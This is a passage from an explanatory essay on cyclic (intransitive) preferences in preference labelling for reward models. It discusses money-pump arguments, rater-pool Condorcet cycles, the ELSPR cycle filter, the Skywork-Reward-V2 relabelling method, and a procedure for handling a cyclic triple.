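She chooses the better title when the salary difference is $500 and the higher salary when the difference is $1,000. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, as someone who ignores small differences in salary would. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C. She then pays $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

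The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) wrote that noticing a cycle in his preferences made him uncomfortable in much the same way as noticing a contradiction in his beliefs. When he considered the three preferences in such a cycle together, he found that he no longer held at least one of them. He admitted that he could not refute someone who would rather follow her own taste than his axioms.

### Can foresight stop the pump?

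The professor can avoid the dean's trap by thinking ahead. She knows that she would pay for A at the third exchange, so accepting the second would leave her with A and less money. She would rather keep C, so she stops after the first exchange.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a different pump that works on people who think ahead. The professor again starts with A and knows she will get up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

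1. Pay a small amount to keep A.
2. Exchange A for B at no cost.
3. Exchange A for C at no cost.

If she reached the third offer, she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and paying to keep A. She prefers A to B even at a small cost, so she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

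This is a good reply to the foresight objection, but it matters less for labelling than for the theory of rationality. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims that cyclic preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, not that they are likely to have bad effects. Nobody is offering the raters trades, and a developer needs to know what a cycle does to the trained model.

### Does a response's value depend on its rival?

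Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, defend some cycles on the grounds that the value of a choice can depend on the rejected option. Suppose runner A beats B in 55% of races, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 65%. Someone who wins a fixed prize for picking the winner should back A against B, B against C, and C against A. In a race between A and B, she wouldn't pay to move her bet from A to C, because C isn't running. If she could also pay to change which two runners compete, she would stop once she was backing C against A, because that bet gives her the best chance of winning.

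They find this reasoning less convincing for a choice between pies. A diner may like knowing that she chose the best pie available, but her enjoyment depends mainly on how good the pie is. She would rather have a delicious pie that is second best than a horrible one that is the best on the tray.

Judgements of responses can resemble either case. On a leaderboard or in the game behind Nash learning, the payoff depends only on winning, as it does for the bettor. A user who asks about compound interest is more like the diner, because the explanation itself matters to her. She usually sees one response and never learns what it beat.

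This defence also has a limit, because if an option became a different one whenever its rival changed, no set of choices could count as cyclic. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. By that standard, response A is normally the same option whether the rater compares it with B or C, because the user gets the same text.

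A better defence of raters is that comparing attributes one at a time saves effort. Bar-Hillel and Margalit liken it to rounding in arithmetic. If this shortcut fails only when two options are nearly equal in value, then the choice among the responses in a cycle matters little. Baumann (2022) goes further in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, arguing that some cycles are fully rational because the importance of a difference need not be proportional to its size.

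### A pool of raters is not one person

Savage's argument does not apply to a pool of raters, because when consistent raters produce a Condorcet cycle, none of them has an inconsistency to feel uncomfortable about. Bar-Hillel and Margalit write that societies can hardly be said to have preferences at all, and they attribute the cycle to majority rule.

The money pump also works on a pool of raters that decides by majority vote. Suppose the pool starts with A and is split equally among raters who prioritize accuracy, completeness and clarity. Two of the three groups would vote to pay to switch from A to C, two would vote to pay to switch from C to B, and two would vote to pay to switch from B back to A. The pool has then paid three times to end up where it started, so everyone is worse off, even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

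Majority rule also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a developer picks the best of the three responses by knockout. If A and C are compared first, C wins and then loses to B. Starting with A and B makes C the winner, and starting with B and C makes A the winner. In a cycle like this, the response that sits out the first round always wins, so developers should not use a knockout to choose which response to train on.

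Whether the pool's cycle is a mistake depends on what the raters are judging. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss a panel of doctors choosing a treatment for one patient. The panel has a single aim, the patient's welfare, so its choices should perhaps meet the standards for an individual's choices. Similarly, a cycle means that some raters are wrong if they are judging which response has fewer factual errors, but not if they are saying which poem they like.

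### Removing cycles from the training data

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, suspected that poor training data make AI judges less consistent, so they developed a way to filter it. Their method has five steps:

1. An AI judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compares every pair of responses from 14 models to the same question, in both orders.
2. The researchers draw a graph with an arrow from each losing response to the winner. If the verdict changes with the order, they draw arrows both ways and treat the pair as a tie.
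3. They find the groups in which a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. Any cycle lies inside such a group.
4. They reorder each group by how many wins each response has, counting equal numbers as ties.
5. They delete every label that disagrees with the new order.

The filter removed about a fifth of the labels. The researchers trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either the full or the filtered data, and tested it on responses from seven other models. The smaller judge's figures are averages over five training sets.

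| Judge | Responses in cyclic groups | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 67.96% | 68.9% |
| Smaller judge, all labels | 64.28% | 66.5% |
| Smaller judge, filtered labels | 50.50% | 67.1% |

Filtering made the judge more consistent, whereas deleting a random fifth of the labels had almost no effect on the share of responses in cyclic groups. Filtering worked about as well with a Llama model. But agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 650 test questions. Qwen2.5-Max had the most responses in cyclic groups and still agreed with people most often, so a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

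The percentages in the middle column are much higher than the cycle rates in earlier studies because they measure something different. If a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that it prefers the worst to the best, all seven fall into one cyclic group, although only five of the 35 sets of three are cyclic. A tie between the best and worst would also put all seven in one group, without creating a strict cycle.

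Some of the benefit may come from reducing position bias. When a verdict changes with the order of the responses, the filter keeps at most one of the two labels. Yu and colleagues did not test a filter that removed only these order-dependent labels, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from removing cycles.

The filter treats a real tradeoff the same way as a mistake. In the compound interest example, each response has one win within the cycle, so the rule makes all three pairs ties. The judge had to pick a winner every time, so none of its labels match and the filter deletes them all. Yu and colleagues describe nearly the same example, using rigor, vividness and richness, and attribute the cycle to conflicting criteria, but their filter would still discard it.

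Deleting only one of the three labels would be worse, because the other two would then form a ranking. The developer's choice of which label to delete would decide which response a scalar reward model ranks first, as with pairs that nobody compares.

Filtering out cycles also leaves most errors in place. The rater with a fixed ranking and a 10% error rate makes at least one mistake in 27% of her passes through the three pairs, but only 9% of her passes are cyclic. In the other 18%, her mistakes produce a consistent but wrong ranking.

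### Using a reward model to decide what to relabel

Labelling is expensive, so a developer may want to concentrate it where existing labels seem unreliable. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with a Bradley-Terry reward model. They trained the model on labels from AI models and tested it on pairs that people had checked by looking up facts with search engines and running code where necessary.

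For each checked pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose. The researchers then looked for k similar pairs among their unchecked data:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

The brackets mean rounding up. The method selects eight similar pairs after a wrong prediction and one after a correct prediction with 90% confidence. A group of AI models relabelled the selected pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the researchers retrained the reward model. They repeated this process eight times and collected about a million pairs.

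They then moved to a much larger dataset, where they kept pairs without relabelling them if the reward model was confident that the existing label was right. Their final training set had 26 million pairs.

This method targets errors of any kind, but it would also respond to cycles. A scalar model cannot represent a cycle, so it must give the winning response in at least one of the comparisons a probability of 50% or less. That comparison would lead the researchers to collect eight similar pairs.

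A conflict between a reward model's prediction and a label is a reason to check the label but not to reverse it. For example, the model fitted to the uneven cycle predicts the opposite of two labels that correctly record what most raters prefer. If the people or AI models relabeling these pairs can see the predictions, they may wrongly change the labels to match.

One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion. It scored 78.2% on RewardBench 2, where the best average for the hybrid model that represents cycles was 70.95%. The comparison with the hybrid model is rough, because the two used different base models and very different amounts of training data. Still, the results show that a scalar model can improve a great deal through better data without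 representing cycles.

### What a labelling team can do

Showing a rater all three responses together may help her notice a conflict and resolve it, as Savage did. Bar-Hillel and Margalit write that people are more inclined to weigh attributes against each other once they realise that their choices form a cycle. But in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, people's rankings of three gambles often contradicted their choices between pairs, so a ranking can replace a rater's pairwise preference without explaining why she had it.

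Requiring a rater to rank the responses, as Tullock suggested for May's students, hides the tradeoff without settling it, because she may rank A first without deciding that accuracy matters more than clarity. A better approach is to show her the cycle, ask which judgement, if any, she would change, and record her reason.

Allowing ties removes the noise that forced choices add, but it can increase measured non-transitivity. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Max declare ties, the average share of responses in cyclic groups rose from 68.0% to 76.6%. A team that allows ties should therefore count strict cycles separately.

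Telling raters which attribute takes priority prevents cycles if they apply the rule strictly, so that accuracy, for example, always comes first and the other attributes only break exact ties. Cycles can return if raters are allowed to ignore small differences in accuracy. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that the employer in Tversky's hiring example could rank applicants by IQ even when their scores are close. This would give a consistent ranking and change his choice only between applicants with similar qualifications.

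Raters need to know how to resolve conflicts between criteria, because a longer list of criteria is not enough to prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that a rater who prefers one option to another only if it is better on at least eleven of twelve attributes can still form a cycle among twelve options. The earlier experiments with AI judges also gave no sign that checklists or fixed criteria reduce cycles.

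The best evidence supports asking the same rater again. In Rose's study of crimes, more than 90% of the original cycles did not recur two months later. Asking again also costs less than a new labelling scheme, and the team does not have to decide in advance which attribute matters most.

### When is a cycle worth keeping?

A cycle contains useful information if it recurs when the same rater labels the pairs again and follows attributes that a researcher can identify. Both conditions are needed, because a rater might miss the same factual error every time or always favour the first response, and a researcher can often find a plausible explanation based on attributes after seeing the labels.

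Keeping the cycle means storing all three judgements with the rater's identity and the attribute scores. A general preference model can learn from them. A developer who trains a scalar reward model can still use the judgements to test whether the trained policy favours one attribute more than intended.

### A procedure for one cyclic triple

Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A among the three responses about compound interest. The developer can work through four steps.

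The first step is to have the same rater judge all three pairs at least twice more, mixed in with other comparisons and with the order of the responses reversed on some passes. Suppose that one rater in twenty has a real cyclic preference here, which is close to Birnbaum and Gutierrez's estimate for gambles. Suppose also that the other raters each have one of the three rankings in the attribute table, and that everyone errs on 10% of choices. The chance that the cycle is real then depends on how often it appears.

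| Passes, all with the same cycle | Chance that the cycle is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 97% |

A single cycle is more likely to be a mistake than a real preference, but three identical ones are strong evidence that the preference is real. If the cycle disappears on relabeling, the developer can use the rater's majority answer for each pair. She should also relabel some triples that looked consistent, to estimate the error rate and to catch the mistakes they contain.

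Next, she has several other people judge all three pairs and examines each person's answers before pooling them. If everyone has a consistent ranking but the majorities form a cycle, the raters disagree about what matters. If several people individually produce the same cycle, they probably compare the responses in the same way.

She then has raters who have not seen the earlier labels score each response separately for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and has someone check the facts. If the scores rotate as in the original table, choosing the response that scores higher on more attributes would produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. If the scores are nearly equal, the raters may be unable to tell the responses apart. If the fact check finds an error that raters missed, they should judge the affected pairs again.

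Finally, she chooses what to do with the labels.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The cycle does not recur | Resolve it with each pair's majority label |
| The responses are too close to tell apart | Replace all three labels with ties |
| Raters have different consistent rankings | Keep each person's ranking separate |
| The same rater repeats the cycle and the attributes explain it | Keep all three labels, or set a priority |

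Setting a priority reverses exactly one label in this example. If accuracy comes first, C over A becomes A over C. If completeness comes first, A over B becomes B over A, and if clarity comes first, B over C becomes C over B. For an explanation of compound interest, accuracy is the obvious priority. The rater did not make a mistake, so the developer should keep the rater's original answer and record the change as her own decision about what the model should do.
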